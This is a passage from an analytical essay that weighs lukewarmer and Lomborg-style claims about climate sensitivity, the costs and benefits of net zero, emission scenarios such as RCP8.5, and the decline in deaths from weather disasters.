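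The following year Lewis and the science writer Marcel Crok published a report with the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a group that the former British finance minister Nigel Lawson set up to oppose climate policies. Lewis and Crok accused the IPCC of hiding good news. Their main estimate was that the world would have warmed by 1.35°C at the moment when carbon dioxide doubles, before the oceans have fully warmed. This figure, called the transient climate response, was about a quarter below the average of the climate models.

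Pidcock (2014) reported two replies from climate scientists in *Scientists challenge climate skeptic claims that UN panel overestimates warming*. Steven Sherwood accused Lewis and Crok of picking the few lines of evidence that pointed to low sensitivity. Allen and Forster instead worked out what would happen if Lewis and Crok were right. Allen calculated that the changes expected by 2050 would arrive in the early 2060s. Forster found that, with very high emissions, the world in 2100 would still be about 3°C warmer than before industrialisation.

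The second reply weakens the lukewarmers' policy conclusions more. A delay of ten years or so is valuable because it gives people more time to develop cheap clean energy, but the problem remains serious. Forster's figure implies more than 2°C of warming this century, over twice Ridley's guess. The decades before 2010 don't support that guess either. In the data Otto and colleagues used, each decade from the 1970s to the 2000s was 0.17 or 0.18°C warmer than the last. Warming of only 1°C in a century would require that rate to fall by almost half.

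In 2020 a team led by Sherwood published the most thorough assessment of climate sensitivity so far. It combined evidence from the recent past, ancient climates and the physics of individual feedbacks. This made low values much less plausible, because all three kinds of evidence would have to be wrong in the same direction for sensitivity to be low. As the team explained on Skeptical Science, the likely range was 2.6 to 4.1°C, with less than a 5% chance of a value below 2°C and a 6 to 18% chance of one above 4.5°C. The IPCC's 2021 report adopted a likely range of 2.5 to 4.0°C and a best estimate of 3°C.

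Lewis replied in *Climate Dynamics* in 2022. He used the same equations as Sherwood's team but changed the statistical method, corrected what he considered errors and replaced several inputs with ones he thought better justified. These changes lowered the median estimate to 2.16°C, with a likely range of 1.75 to 2.7°C. His paper was serious work, and it showed that the assessment depends on expert judgement about the inputs. But Lewis's estimate depends on such judgement just as much, and other researchers have mostly stayed close to 3°C.

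### New evidence in both directions

Some later work supports the lukewarmers, but only slightly. *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity* (Zhou, Dou and colleagues, 2026) compared climate models with satellite data and found that the models had too little ice in their clouds. When ice turns to liquid in a warming climate, clouds reflect more sunlight, so models with too little ice underestimate this cooling effect. Correcting this underestimate lowered the median climate sensitivity from 3.2 to 3.0°C. The necessary data were available for only eight models, but three sets of satellite observations gave similar results.

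Other measurements provide evidence against low climate sensitivity. Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, looked at the gap between the sunlight the Earth absorbs and the heat it gives off. The gap grew between 2001 and 2023, and models with low climate sensitivity failed to reproduce that growth. Myhre and Forster, a co-author of the paper, had both worked with Lewis on the 2.0°C estimate.

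Their finding depends partly on aerosols, because less pollution also lets in more sunlight. Earlier studies attributed about half of the increase in absorbed sunlight to cleaner air. But *Negligible contribution from aerosols to recent trends in Earth's energy imbalance* (Park and Soden, 2025) found almost no net effect worldwide, because wildfires and volcanic activity in the Southern Hemisphere had offset the cleaner air in the north. If that is right, cloud feedbacks or natural variation must explain more of the trend.

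The record heat of 2023 and 2024 also raised the question of whether earlier estimates were too low. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (2026) took those years into account and put the transient response at about 1.8°C. That matches the IPCC's best estimate and is a third higher than Lewis and Crok's.

The next table sets the main estimates side by side.

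| Assessment | Central estimate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2007 | 3°C | 2–4.5°C |
| IPCC, 2013 | none | 1.5–4.5°C |
| Sherwood's team, 2020 | slightly above 3°C | 2.6–4.1°C |
| IPCC, 2021 | 3°C | 2.5–4.0°C |
| Lewis, 2022 | 2.16°C | 1.75–2.7°C |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2026 | 3.0°C | 2.5–3.7°C |

Some lukewarmers' claims have held up better than others. The median estimate of climate sensitivity is 3.0°C, which gives Mosher about an even chance of winning his bet. A sensitivity below 2°C would make warming mild enough for most of Ridley's conclusions to hold, but it now looks unlikely.

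Worst-case estimates have fallen too. The study that Cline used for his value-at-risk tax gave a 5% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 9.3°C. The studies that Weitzman collected put that 5% threshold at 7°C on average, and Zhou and colleagues put it at 4.5°C. Evidence from the last ice age has helped to lower it. Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2024), in *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates*, argued that the pattern of cooling around the ice sheets had made the climate look more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is. ScienceBlog's *New Study Reduces Absolute Worst-Case Warming Scenario* reported that their result left most warming estimates unchanged but made the very worst less likely. Accounting for the pattern effect raises estimates based on recent warming and lowers those based on the ice age, which brings them closer together.

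*Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) used simulated observations to test how quickly scientists could learn the true climate sensitivity. They could probably confirm a low value by the end of this century, but if sensitivity is high, another 80 years of observations would still not be enough to determine its value. This weakens Nordhaus's argument that people can learn how bad the problem is and change course, at least for the high-sensitivity outcomes that worried Weitzman.

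### Does the first 2°C of warming do more good than harm?

Many lukewarmers go further and claim that mild warming is good for people. Some of the benefits are real. Fewer people die of cold, ships can use Arctic routes, and crops grow faster with more carbon dioxide in the air. Ridley relied on the economist Richard Tol to judge whether these benefits outweigh the harm.

Tol's 2009 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, "The Economic Effects of Climate Change", fitted a curve to published estimates of how warming would affect human welfare. The curve showed a net gain from modest warming and a net loss from greater warming. In October 2013 Ridley based a Spectator cover story on it, headlined "Why climate change is good for the world". In January 2018 he was still telling the House of Lords that climate economists agreed the effects would be positive for another 40 or 50 years.

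In a commentary published by the LSE, Bob Ward wrote that he had checked Tol's sources after reading Ridley's article and found that Tol had recorded some studies' losses as gains. Tol blamed "gremlins" for the mistakes and issued corrections in 2014, but maintained that the results had not changed significantly. The journal's editors were not satisfied and published their own note, replacing the curve with a plot of the separate estimates because several outside reviewers doubted that a line through such different studies meant anything.

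Ward is not a neutral source, since he is the communications director of a climate institute and has feuded with Ridley for years. But Nordhaus, who shared much of Tol's approach and had no obvious motive to embarrass him, came to a similar conclusion with Andrew Moffat in 2017. They tried to reproduce Tol's data and reported that 10 of his 21 estimates were inaccurate or impossible to replicate.

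In a 2018 survey of 27 estimates from 22 studies, Tol again concluded that the first part of the warming is beneficial, with his new line staying positive up to about 1.6°C. According to Ward, only two of the studies found any gain. One put it at no more than 0.1% of income and counted only effects on markets, leaving out health, ecosystems and extreme weather. The other, Tol's own 2002 study, was the main reason the line stayed above zero. It assumed large gains for farming and omitted a long list of harms.

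Tol, the economist who produced the best-known evidence for net benefits, has since changed his conclusion. In a 2024 survey in *Energy Policy*, which used more data, he found a negative central estimate of the economic impact at every level of warming. He still thought the uncertainty was very large, and that poor countries were much more vulnerable than rich ones.

### Total benefit and the next tonne

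Even the original curve would not have justified Ridley's conclusion, because governments don't get to choose between today's climate and the one people had in 1850. They can affect only the warming still to come. Suppose that T degrees of warming change income by 2T − T² percent:

| Warming so far | Total effect on income | Effect of a further 0.1°C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5°C | +0.75% | +0.09% |
| 1.0°C | +1.00% | −0.01% |
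| 1.5°C | +0.75% | −0.11% |
| 2.0°C | 0 | −0.21% |
| 2.5°C | −1.25% | −0.31% |

On a curve like this one, the benefits of warming peak at 1°C, and every further tenth of a degree makes people poorer. At 1.5°C they are still better off than they would have been without any warming, so someone could truthfully say that climate change has been good for them. But the world has already warmed by more than 1°C, so each extra tonne of carbon dioxide now does harm, and paying something to avoid it makes sense well before the total effect turns negative.

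Tol did not draw the same conclusion from his work as Ridley did. The UK Climate Change Committee's *Is climate change a global benefit?*, a 2013 reply to articles by Ridley and Lomborg, conceded that some economic models showed a net gain from up to about 2°C of further warming, while others showed a loss. But it quoted the conclusion of the study both men relied on, that emission cuts "should err on the ambitious side". Tol favoured only a low carbon tax, but even a low tax makes sense only if additional emissions do harm.

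## 2015 to 2026: what the Paris Agreement and net zero cost, and what they save

In the Paris Agreement of December 2015, governments promised to go much further than Tol's low carbon tax. They agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C, and countries submitted pledges that ran to 2025 or 2030. Lomborg calculated that these pledges would make almost no difference to the temperature in 2100. A larger goal is net zero by 2050, which means that by then people put no more greenhouse gas into the air than they take out. Lomborg has argued more recently that this goal costs about ten times what it saves.

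### The Paris pledges and the seventy years after them

Lomborg's *Impact of Current Climate Proposals* used MAGICC, a standard climate model, to estimate how much the 2015 pledges would reduce warming in 2100. The estimates were 0.031°C for the American pledge, 0.053°C for the European Union's and 0.048°C for China's. The Fraser Institute's *What will the Paris climate conference actually accomplish?* reports that he found a reduction of 0.05°C for all countries together in a pessimistic case and 0.17°C in an optimistic one. He gave the lower figure to a committee of the US House of Representatives in *The impact and cost of the 2015 Paris Climate Summit* (Lomborg 2015).

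His press release, *Paris climate promises will reduce temperatures by just 0.05°C in 2100*, explains the method. He took a forecast of emissions without the pledges, estimated their effect on it, extended the policy through the century and compared the resulting temperatures with and without the pledges. He generously assumed the pledges would cut emissions by 6.8 billion tonnes, when the United Nations' best estimate was 3.6 billion.

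Lomborg was much less generous about emissions cuts after 2030. *Comment on ‘Impact of Current Climate Proposals’ by Bjorn Lomborg* (Ward 2015), by Bob Ward, the LSE critic who had checked Tol's sources, called this a fundamental flaw. It attributed Lomborg's results almost entirely to his assumption that American, European and Chinese emissions would never fall any further after 2030 and in most cases would rise. Climate Action Tracker's *Lomborg misses the turn* (2015) made the same criticism, though it put Lomborg's result at about 0.02°C, well below his own figures.

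A rule of thumb from Lomborg's later book *False Alarm* shows how much this matters. He assumes that 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide cause 0.8°F (0.44°C) of warming, and estimates that the cuts pledged up to 2030 total 64 billion tonnes. The table applies that rule to three possible futures, assuming a yearly cut of 6.8 billion tonnes in 2030.

| After 2030 | Total cut by 2100 | Less warming in 2100 |
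|---|---|---|
| Countries drop the policy | 64 billion tonnes | 0.03°C |
| They keep cutting 6.8 billion tonnes a year | 540 billion tonnes | 0.24°C |
| Cuts grow to 40 billion tonnes a year by 2070, then stay there | 2,200 billion tonnes | 1.0°C |

Countries do exactly the same thing until 2030 in all three rows.

Another critic, the climate blogger Joseph Romm, had relied on much larger estimates of the pledges' effect from the research group Climate Interactive. Lomborg replied that those estimates came from an exaggerated forecast of emissions without the pledges. He has a point, because a higher forecast makes the same pledge look more effective. He also noted that MIT researchers had found a similar effect to his, and they too had extended the cuts without deepening them. He left out China's promise that its emissions would peak, saying it didn't belong in an analysis of pledges for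 2016 to 2030 and would change little anyway.

Lomborg's calculation is a fair estimate of what the first pledges would achieve if nothing followed them, but a poor estimate of what the agreement would achieve, since governments designed it so that countries would submit stronger pledges later. He could reasonably say that a promise to make stronger pledges isn't worth much, but by 2020 Britain and many other countries had plans for net zero.

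In a journal article, Lomborg (2020) estimated that the Paris pledges would cost $819 billion to $1,890 billion a year in 2030, return 11 cents on the dollar and deliver only 1% of the emission cuts needed for 1.5°C. If the pledged cuts of 64 billion tonnes are 1% of what is needed, the full requirement is about 6,400 billion tonnes, which can only be a total for the whole century. So he seems to have compared about fifteen years of cuts with more than eighty years of requirements. He repeated the 1% figure in *A klímacsúcs kudarca valójában jó hírt jelent a bolygónk számára* (Lomborg 2026), an article for a Hungarian business site after the November 2026 climate summit.

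The 2020 article also argued that people would be better off in a future of fast growth powered by fossil fuels than in a "sustainable" one, even after subtracting climate damage. That may be true of the two scenarios he compared. But the people who wrote the scenarios assumed the difference in growth, so the comparison isn't evidence that cutting emissions would slow growth.

### How the "optimal" warming moved

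*False Alarm* (2020) made the bolder claim that the best policy would let the world warm by 3.75°C by 2100. Ward (2020), in *A closer examination of the fantastical numbers in Bjorn Lomborg’s new book*, traced this number back to a 2018 paper in which Nordhaus used the 2016 edition of DICE and put the best level of warming at 3.5°C in 2100 and 4°C in 2150. Lomborg then doubled the cost of cutting emissions, on the grounds that real governments choose wasteful policies, and this raised the best level for 2100 by 0.25°C.

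He had some evidence for the doubling. A 2009 paper by Christoph Böhringer and colleagues found that the least efficient mix of policies for meeting the European Union's 2020 target raised the loss of welfare by 67, 98 or 127%, depending on the model. An American study found that rules requiring a share of renewable electricity cost about twice as much as the cheapest way of making the same cuts. But Böhringer's team called their numbers "ballpark estimates", and the difference in the American study was smaller for deeper cuts. Ward also reports that the European Union met its 2020 target six years early and that carbon prices stayed well below forecasts, though the recession after 2008 helped with both. Neither study justifies doubling the cost of every climate policy in the world for a century.

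Ward spent much of his review on the doubling, but it matters surprisingly little. Most of the 3.75°C was already in Nordhaus's result, and a simplified version of DICE shows why. Suppose that the world would warm by 4°C without any policy, that damage grows with the square of warming, and that the cost of policy grows with the square of the warming avoided. If c and d measure how large the costs and the damage are, the total to minimise is

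c × (4 − T)² + d × T²

and the best level of warming is

T = 4 ÷ (1 + d ÷ c)

Nordhaus's 3.5°C implies that d ÷ c is 1/7. The rest of the table comes from changing that ratio. In the discounting rows, the damage is assumed to arrive 50 years after the spending, so its present value is about 4.3 times as high at a 2% discount rate as at 5%.

| Change to the inputs | Best warming in 2100 |
|---|---|
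| None (Nordhaus, 2018) | 3.5°C |
| Costs doubled, as in *False Alarm* | 3.7°C |
| Damage doubled | 3.1°C |
| Discount rate of 2% instead of 5% | 2.5°C |
| Damage doubled and discount rate of 2% | 1.8°C |

The formula gives a result close to Lomborg's 3.75°C, so it is probably a decent guide to the effects of the other changes. The discount rate moves the optimum most, and a lower rate combined with higher damage brings it below the Paris limit of 2°C.

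Martin Hänsel and colleagues reached a similar result with DICE in July 2020, the month newspapers were running extracts from Lomborg's arguments. They updated the model's carbon cycle, the link between greenhouse gases and temperature, and the damage estimates, then ran it with many experts' views on how to weigh the welfare of later generations. Under about three quarters of those views, the best policy limited warming to 2°C or less, and under about a third it limited warming to 1.5°C or less. Ward, who quotes the paper at length, concluded that Lomborg's 3.75°C optimum was completely obsolete. That goes a little too far, since about a quarter of the views still led to an optimum above 2°C, but most led to one well below Lomborg's.

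Nordhaus revised his own earlier results in the 2023 edition of DICE. He and Barrage list among their main results a significantly lower optimal temperature, a lower cost of reaching 2°C and a much higher social cost of carbon. They changed the carbon cycle, the discount rates and the treatment of other greenhouse gases at the same time, so it is hard to say exactly how much each change contributed, but the near-doubling of damage probably contributed most. Their discount rate still begins at around 4.5%, and lowering it from 5% to an average of about 4.1% over 50 years raises the present value of damage at the end of that period by only about half.

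In studies that use discount rates as low as 2%, the choice of rate affects the estimated social cost of carbon more than any other factor. Naked Capitalism's *New study more than triples estimated costs of climate change damages* (2022) describes a paper in *Nature* that put that cost at $185 a tonne. Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 2% alone more than doubled the estimate.

### What cutting emissions costs

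Cost estimates for net zero vary so widely that they almost certainly measure different things. *What climate spending really costs the world*, a 2025 opinion article in The Jakarta Post, gives $15 trillion to $37 trillion a year for the whole century, or 15 to 37% of today's world GDP. The consultancy McKinsey estimated $9.2 trillion a year, but Barrett (2022) reports that this figure is capital spending, and that McKinsey warned against treating it merely as a cost because much of it earns a return. For example, a family that buys an electric car spends its full price, but going electric costs them only what they spend beyond the price and fuel of the petrol car they would have bought instead.

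Estimates of this net cost have fallen sharply since the Stern Review of 2006, according to a 2021 article by Adair Turner, a former chair of Britain's Climate Change Committee. By 2021, the committee expected net zero to reduce British GDP by only 0.5% in 2050. It has since put the cost at about 0.2% of GDP, according to Murray's *'The transition will lead to savings overall'*.

The main reason is that clean technology got cheap faster than almost anyone forecast. In an August 2026 critique of Lomborg, Jendrischik cites a comparison of 2,905 model forecasts of the price of solar power, all of which underestimated how fast it would fall. This should worry anyone who relies on cost estimates from older models, because small errors in a yearly rate compound. After a decade, a price that falls by 5% a year is at about 60% of its original level, and one that falls by 15% a year is at about 20%.

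Jendrischik also objects to Lomborg's plan to fund research instead of subsidising today's wind and solar farms. Solar panels became cheap while factories were mass-producing them, whereas carbon capture never had a mass market and stayed expensive. This is a good objection to replacing deployment with research, but it doesn't weaken the case for spending more on research.

The critics answer that the price of a solar panel is a poor guide to the price of reliable electricity. Halligan's *Bjorn Lomborg reveals the UK's 'net zero' ambitions will reduce UK GDP* describes an interview in which Lomborg compared relying on wind and sun to owning one car that runs on renewables and a second that burns petrol for when the weather is wrong. By his account, batteries can cover perhaps half an hour, but a country needs months.

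The comparison with a second car is right that backup has to be paid for all year, but it leaves out the savings on fuel. A gas power station burns far less gas if it runs only in still, dark weeks. So a country can get a large share of its electricity from wind and sun without much trouble, and the cost of backup rises steeply only as it tries to replace the last of the gas. That steep rise is a serious argument against a strict deadline, but a weak one against building more wind and solar now.

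Climate Skeptic's *No, The 'Benefits' of Net Zero Do Not Outweigh its Costs*, from a campaigning blog, presents David Turver's more detailed attack on the British figures. Turver argues that the Climate Change Committee's cost for offshore wind is too low by a factor of 2.5, that its cost for solar is half what the evidence shows, and that nobody can borrow at the 3.5% it assumes when 30-year government bonds pay 5.3%. Interest rates matter a lot for wind and solar because nearly all the spending comes at the start. Repaying a 25-year loan for a wind farm costs about 20% more each year at 5.3% than at 3.5%. However, bond yields include expected inflation, while British government appraisals normally use rates that exclude it. If the committee did the same, the gap between the rates after adjusting for inflation is small for government borrowing, though not for a household taking out a car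 loan.

Lomborg's other evidence is that electricity in the European Union costs about twice as much as in the United States and almost three times as much as in China. European bills also reflect taxes and imported gas, so he can't attribute the whole difference to climate policy. But falling solar panel prices have not given Europeans cheap electricity so far, and people who promise that cheaper panels will do so should explain when.

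### Lomborg's net-zero calculator

In November 2026, as delegates met in Antalya, Turkey, for the year's United Nations climate summit, Lomborg was promoting a website called Net Zero Cost Benefit. Users choose a country, or the whole world, and see what net zero by 2050 would cost and save. He describes the method in Portfolio's *Ennyibe kerülne Magyarországnak a nettó zéró kibocsátás 2050-re történő teljesítése* (2026), and the Substack writer kclapp gives further details. It has four parts:

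1. MAGICC calculates the temperature with and without net zero. For the whole world, the difference in 2100 is 1.38°C, as Robson reports in *Lomborg on Net Zero costs and benefits*.
2. For the costs, Lomborg looked through nearly a thousand model runs that the IPCC had collected. Only three reached global net zero by 2050 from today's actual emissions. They put the loss in 2050 at between 3 and 19% of world GDP, and he took the middle one, 7.2%.
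3. For the damage, he averaged recent summaries of the evidence by Tol and Nordhaus. Under current policies, they imply a loss of 1.8 to 2.8% of world GDP by 2100.
4. He added up costs and avoided damage from 2027 to 2100, with a discount rate that starts at about 4.5% and falls to 3.4%.

Worldwide, the costs total $255 trillion and the benefits $24 trillion, or 9 cents of benefits per dollar of cost. The United States gets 15 cents and Canada 31. The temperature effect of 1.38°C is nearly thirty times the 0.05°C that Lomborg publicised for Paris, which again shows how much the estimated effect depends on what countries do after 2030.

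In La Prensa's *El objetivo de cero emisiones netas es malo para Honduras*, Lomborg told readers that none of the data are his. That is true, but he chose the scenarios and decided how to combine them, as kclapp acknowledges. His most important choice was the cost model. Taking the middle one of only three is a sensible default, but it is a weak basis for a figure like $255 trillion.

If the world earns about $110 trillion a year, income grows by 2% and the discount rate averages 4%, all income from 2027 to 2100 is worth about $4,300 trillion today. The cost of net zero is around 6% of that, and the benefit is 0.6%. The cost can total that much only if it stays near 7% of world income for the rest of the century, long after people have replaced the power stations, cars and boilers. Avoided damage never exceeds 2.8% of income. The policy therefore loses money in practically every year, and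 no discount rate would make its benefits exceed its costs.

The next table changes one or two inputs at a time. Each row scales Lomborg's totals in proportion, except where the discount rate changes, which requires a rough reconstruction of the yearly figures.

| Input | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| As published | 9 cents |
| Discount rate of 2% | about 11 cents |
| Higher of the two damage estimates | 11 cents |
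| Most expensive of the three cost models | 4 cents |
| Cheapest of the three cost models | 23 cents |
| Damage of 11% of GDP in 2100 | 45 cents |
| Cheapest cost model and damage of 11% | $1.08 |
| Cost of 0.5% of GDP in 2050 | $1.36 |

Discounting dominates most of this dispute, but it hardly matters here because the costs, like the damage, are spread over the century. The result therefore depends on the estimates of cost and damage. The 11% is the estimate that Neal's team began with, before they added the effects of foreign weather, and it is for a scenario with more warming than current policies would bring. The 0.5% is the Climate Change Committee's old figure for Britain, and countries with more heavy industry and coal would surely pay more. With Lomborg's own damage estimates, net zero by 2050 breaks even at a cost of about 0.7% of world GDP, so his cost estimate would have to be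 almost eleven times too high to change his conclusion.

He also leaves out cleaner air. Ward cites an International Monetary Fund estimate which implies that air pollution from fossil fuels did roughly $2.5 trillion of damage in 2017. If that damage stayed constant and net zero removed it from 2050 onwards, the benefit up to 2100 would be worth about $22 trillion today, nearly as much as all the climate damage avoided. Filters and scrubbers could remove much of the pollution more cheaply, so climate policy should get only some of the credit.

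Extreme losses barely enter the calculation, apart from the small addition for tipping points in Nordhaus's damage formula. It includes no range for climate sensitivity and no allowance for people's willingness to pay extra to avoid a disaster. If we add a 1% chance of losing 90% of income, as in the earlier example, to the 2.3% average loss, avoiding that gamble is worth about 10% of income. If net zero removed it entirely, the return would rise to roughly 40 cents, or to about a dollar using the model with the lowest cost estimate. Lomborg could correctly reply that nobody knows whether the chance is 1% or how much of it net zero would remove, but leaving it out amounts to treating it as zero.

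Many economists disagree with his conclusion. The Institute for Policy Integrity (2021), a think tank at New York University, surveyed 738 of them and found wide agreement that the benefits of net zero by mid-century were likely to justify the costs. Only 34% of those invited took part, and they gave opinions rather than calculations, so the survey can't settle the matter. But it suggests that many specialists expect lower costs or greater damage than Lomborg does.

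Even if his totals are right, they cover only one very demanding target. The calculator compares net zero by 2050 with current policies and tests nothing in between, although the first cuts are much cheaper than the last. Lomborg nevertheless tells Portfolio's readers that climate policy itself costs more than it is worth. That contradicts his support for a moderate carbon tax. It also contradicts the work of Nordhaus, whose model he uses. Nordhaus has found with every version of the model that some further cuts are worth their cost.

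## Were climate dangers exaggerated? Emission scenarios, disaster deaths and a retracted study

Lomborg's case against net zero is mostly about costs, but he and other critics also accuse scientists and journalists of exaggerating the danger. They often point to the RCP8.5 scenario (in which the world burns five times as much coal by 2100), the fall in deaths from natural disasters, and a *Nature* study that its authors have since retracted. The critics have a good point about each, though usually a narrower one than they claim.

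### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Researchers write scenarios to give climate models emissions figures for the rest of the century. RCP8.5 was the highest of four scenarios that climate modellers began using in the early 2010s. The 8.5 is the forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre. A close successor, SSP5-8.5, replaced it in 2017. According to McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, RCP8.5 described a world without any climate policy, and the IPCC projected in its 2013 report that it would lead to about 4.3°C of warming by the end of the century.

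In the RCP8.5 scenario, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold, partly because people turn coal into vehicle fuel when oil runs short. That seemed less strange in 2011, after a decade in which global coal use had grown by nearly half. But Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* that the scenario represented roughly the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios available at the time. Many researchers nevertheless called it "business as usual", as though it were the likely outcome if governments did nothing.

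Critics noticed the problem early. *A closer look at scenario RCP8.5*, a 2015 post on Judith Curry's blog Climate Etc., pointed out that people in the scenario use more than twice as much energy as those in the lowest-emission pathway, although their economy is a third smaller. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for the scenario. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters brought the argument to a much wider audience in *Nature* in 2020, asking scientists to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one.

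Ritchie and Roger Pielke Jr, a political scientist who had contributed to Lomborg's 2009 climate project, were harsher. Their 2021 article in Issues in Science and Technology, *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, called the misuse of scenarios one of the century's most significant failures of scientific integrity.

Some scientists defended the scenario on its record. *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy, 2020) found that total emissions so far were within 1% of those in RCP8.5, and argued that it was the best match until mid-century. This is weak evidence about 2100. Woodwell Climate Research Center's *"Worst case" CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk* mentions that the pathways all use real emissions up to 2005, so they had only had fifteen years to diverge. Yearly emissions have since been closer to RCP4.5, a much lower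 pathway, than to RCP8.5.

A better defence is that researchers need high-emission scenarios to study what happens at high temperatures. Simulations of a 4°C world are useful even if emissions turn out lower than in those scenarios, because the world could still reach 4°C if the climate is very sensitive or if warming releases a lot of carbon from soils and forests. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, had no objection to dropping the words "business as usual" but didn't think the change was very substantive.

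The label matters more than Schmidt allows, because people use it to decide what a policy is worth. In DICE, warming of 4.6°C, roughly what SSP5-8.5 leads to, causes damage of about 7.3% of world output. The 2.9°C now expected in 2100 under current policies causes damage of 2.9%. Presenting the first figure as the cost of keeping current policies would overstate that cost by a factor of two and a half.

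### What replaced it

In April 2026 the team that designs scenarios for the next generation of climate models dropped the old highest-emissions scenario. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, called emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions. Their new High scenario assumes that governments roll back existing policies and clean technology stalls, while the Medium scenario keeps the policies of 2025.

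Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model:

| Scenario | Total CO₂, 2024–2100 | Warming in 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old) | 7,600 billion tonnes | 4.6°C (3.5–6.2°C) |
| High (new) | 3,820 billion tonnes | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4°C) |
| Medium (new) | 2,814 billion tonnes | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9°C) |

Donald Trump announced that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong, but the IPCC had made no such admission and doesn't design these scenarios. A more serious dispute is over how much of the drop from 4.6°C to 2.9°C is real progress. Hausfather, Peters and Forster estimate about 0.7°C, because the average no-policy scenario led to around 3.5°C. Their estimate is credible because the International Energy Agency and Climate Action Tracker had published similar figures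 before the Paris Agreement. Pielke is more sceptical in AEI's *The Battle for Climate Science and Policy Past and Why It Matters*. He objects that SSP5 has coal use per person rising sixfold when it had long been flat, so policy didn't prevent that future because it was never going to happen. On Hausfather's own numbers, Pielke is right about roughly 1°C of the 1.7°C drop.

The lower emission scenarios also weaken one reply to the lukewarmers. Piers Forster calculated that the world would still warm by about 3°C if climate sensitivity were as low as Lewis and Crok estimated. His calculation assumed very high emissions, and the new High scenario would give a smaller figure.

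But the revision is also a problem for Lomborg. His optimum was 3.75°C of warming by 2100, but current policies now lead to 2.9°C, and even abandoning them leads to 3.3°C. Unless climate sensitivity is high, the world would reach his optimum only by emitting more than it would if it abandoned those policies. He could reasonably recalculate the optimum with today's cheaper technology, but that would lower it.

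Very high warming is now less likely this century, though the new scenarios don't rule it out. More than half of the simulations of SSP5-8.5 passed 4.4°C by 2100, compared with one in twenty for the High scenario. Under the Medium scenario, Hausfather puts the chance of reaching 4°C at about 3% by 2100 and 25% by 2150. Under the High scenario, he puts the chance of reaching 4°C by 2150 at about 60%, and the chance of reaching 5°C at about 20%.

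Each of these probabilities assumes a particular path of emissions, and there is no agreement on how likely each path is. Van Vuuren and colleagues assigned no probabilities to the paths, because the methods for doing so involve judgements that researchers don't widely share. They also note that the future could fall outside their range. A single probability of 4°C of warming, which Weitzman's calculations require, still depends on a guess about how governments will behave.

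### Fewer people die in disasters

Lomborg writes in *Why the global retreat from climate alarmism is a good thing* that yearly deaths from storms, floods, droughts and fires fell from nearly half a million in the 1920s to under ten thousand in 2025. The world's population quadrupled over that period, so the risk to each person fell even faster. Human Progress' *Freedom from climate related death risk* puts that risk at 241 deaths per million people a year in the 1920s and 1.5 in the early 2020s.

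The numbers come from EM-DAT, the largest public database of disaster deaths. Its early records are incomplete. In AEI's *Human Progress Versus Climate Evangelism*, Pielke calls the 1920s totals "certainly underestimates" and advises readers to trust them only to within an order of magnitude. If officials missed many deaths a century ago, the true decline is larger than the chart shows, which strengthens Lomborg's case.

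A few enormous disasters account for most of the early totals. The database lists about 3 million deaths from a drought in China that began in 1928 and 1.2 million from the Soviet famine of 1921. Together they make up most of the 4.85 million deaths listed for the 1920s. War and grain seizures contributed heavily to both. Single entries can also be badly wrong. *Are "Climate-Related Deaths" Decreasing?* (2025), a post on a personal blog, reports doubts about the official toll of 1.5 million for a 1965 drought in India, which may have killed as few as 5,000 people. Using the lower figure would reduce the average for the 1960s by about 150,000 deaths a year.

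Storms killed 36,652 people between 2015 and 2025, down from 184,237 in the preceding decade, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. Cyclone Nargis, which killed about 138,000 people in Myanmar in 2008, accounts for nearly all of the difference.

So the long decline in disaster deaths is real, but a quiet decade is weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. Disaster deaths have a fat tail too, so the average for any period depends on whether it includes one of the rare, terrible events. All of these events also occurred with less than 2°C of warming.

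### Better protection or weaker hazards?

Lomborg credits the decline to warnings, infrastructure and wealth, and he is surely right. But this explanation means that the death toll can't show whether the weather itself is getting more dangerous. Roughly,

deaths = hazard × people exposed × deaths per exposed person

where the hazard is how often dangerous weather strikes and how severe it is. Suppose that deaths have fallen to 2% of their former level while the number of people exposed has quadrupled. If the hazard hasn't changed, each exposed person is 200 times safer. If the hazard has doubled, each is 400 times safer from a given event. The death toll is the same in both cases.

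EM-DAT's managers, quoted in the blog post, also warn against inferring causes from their numbers alone. The University of Chicago's *What decades of data reveal about climate disaster deaths* reports that B. B. Cael, a geophysicist, studied nearly 2,000 of the deadliest events since 1988 and found both progress and growing risk.

The decline therefore supports Lomborg's claim that spending on adaptation saves lives, and it refutes the claim that weather disasters kill more people than they used to. But deaths might have fallen further without warming, so the decline doesn't show that warming is harmless.

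Heat is the largest omission. Officials can count the people who drown in a flood, but heat often kills through heart or lung disease, so researchers have to estimate those deaths statistically. The Lancet Countdown, an international research project on climate and health, put heat-related deaths at 546,000 a year between 2012 and 2021, according to AFP. That is more than fifty times Lomborg's figure for 2025. Nobody has a comparable estimate for the 1920s, so it would be unfair to add heat deaths only to the recent total.

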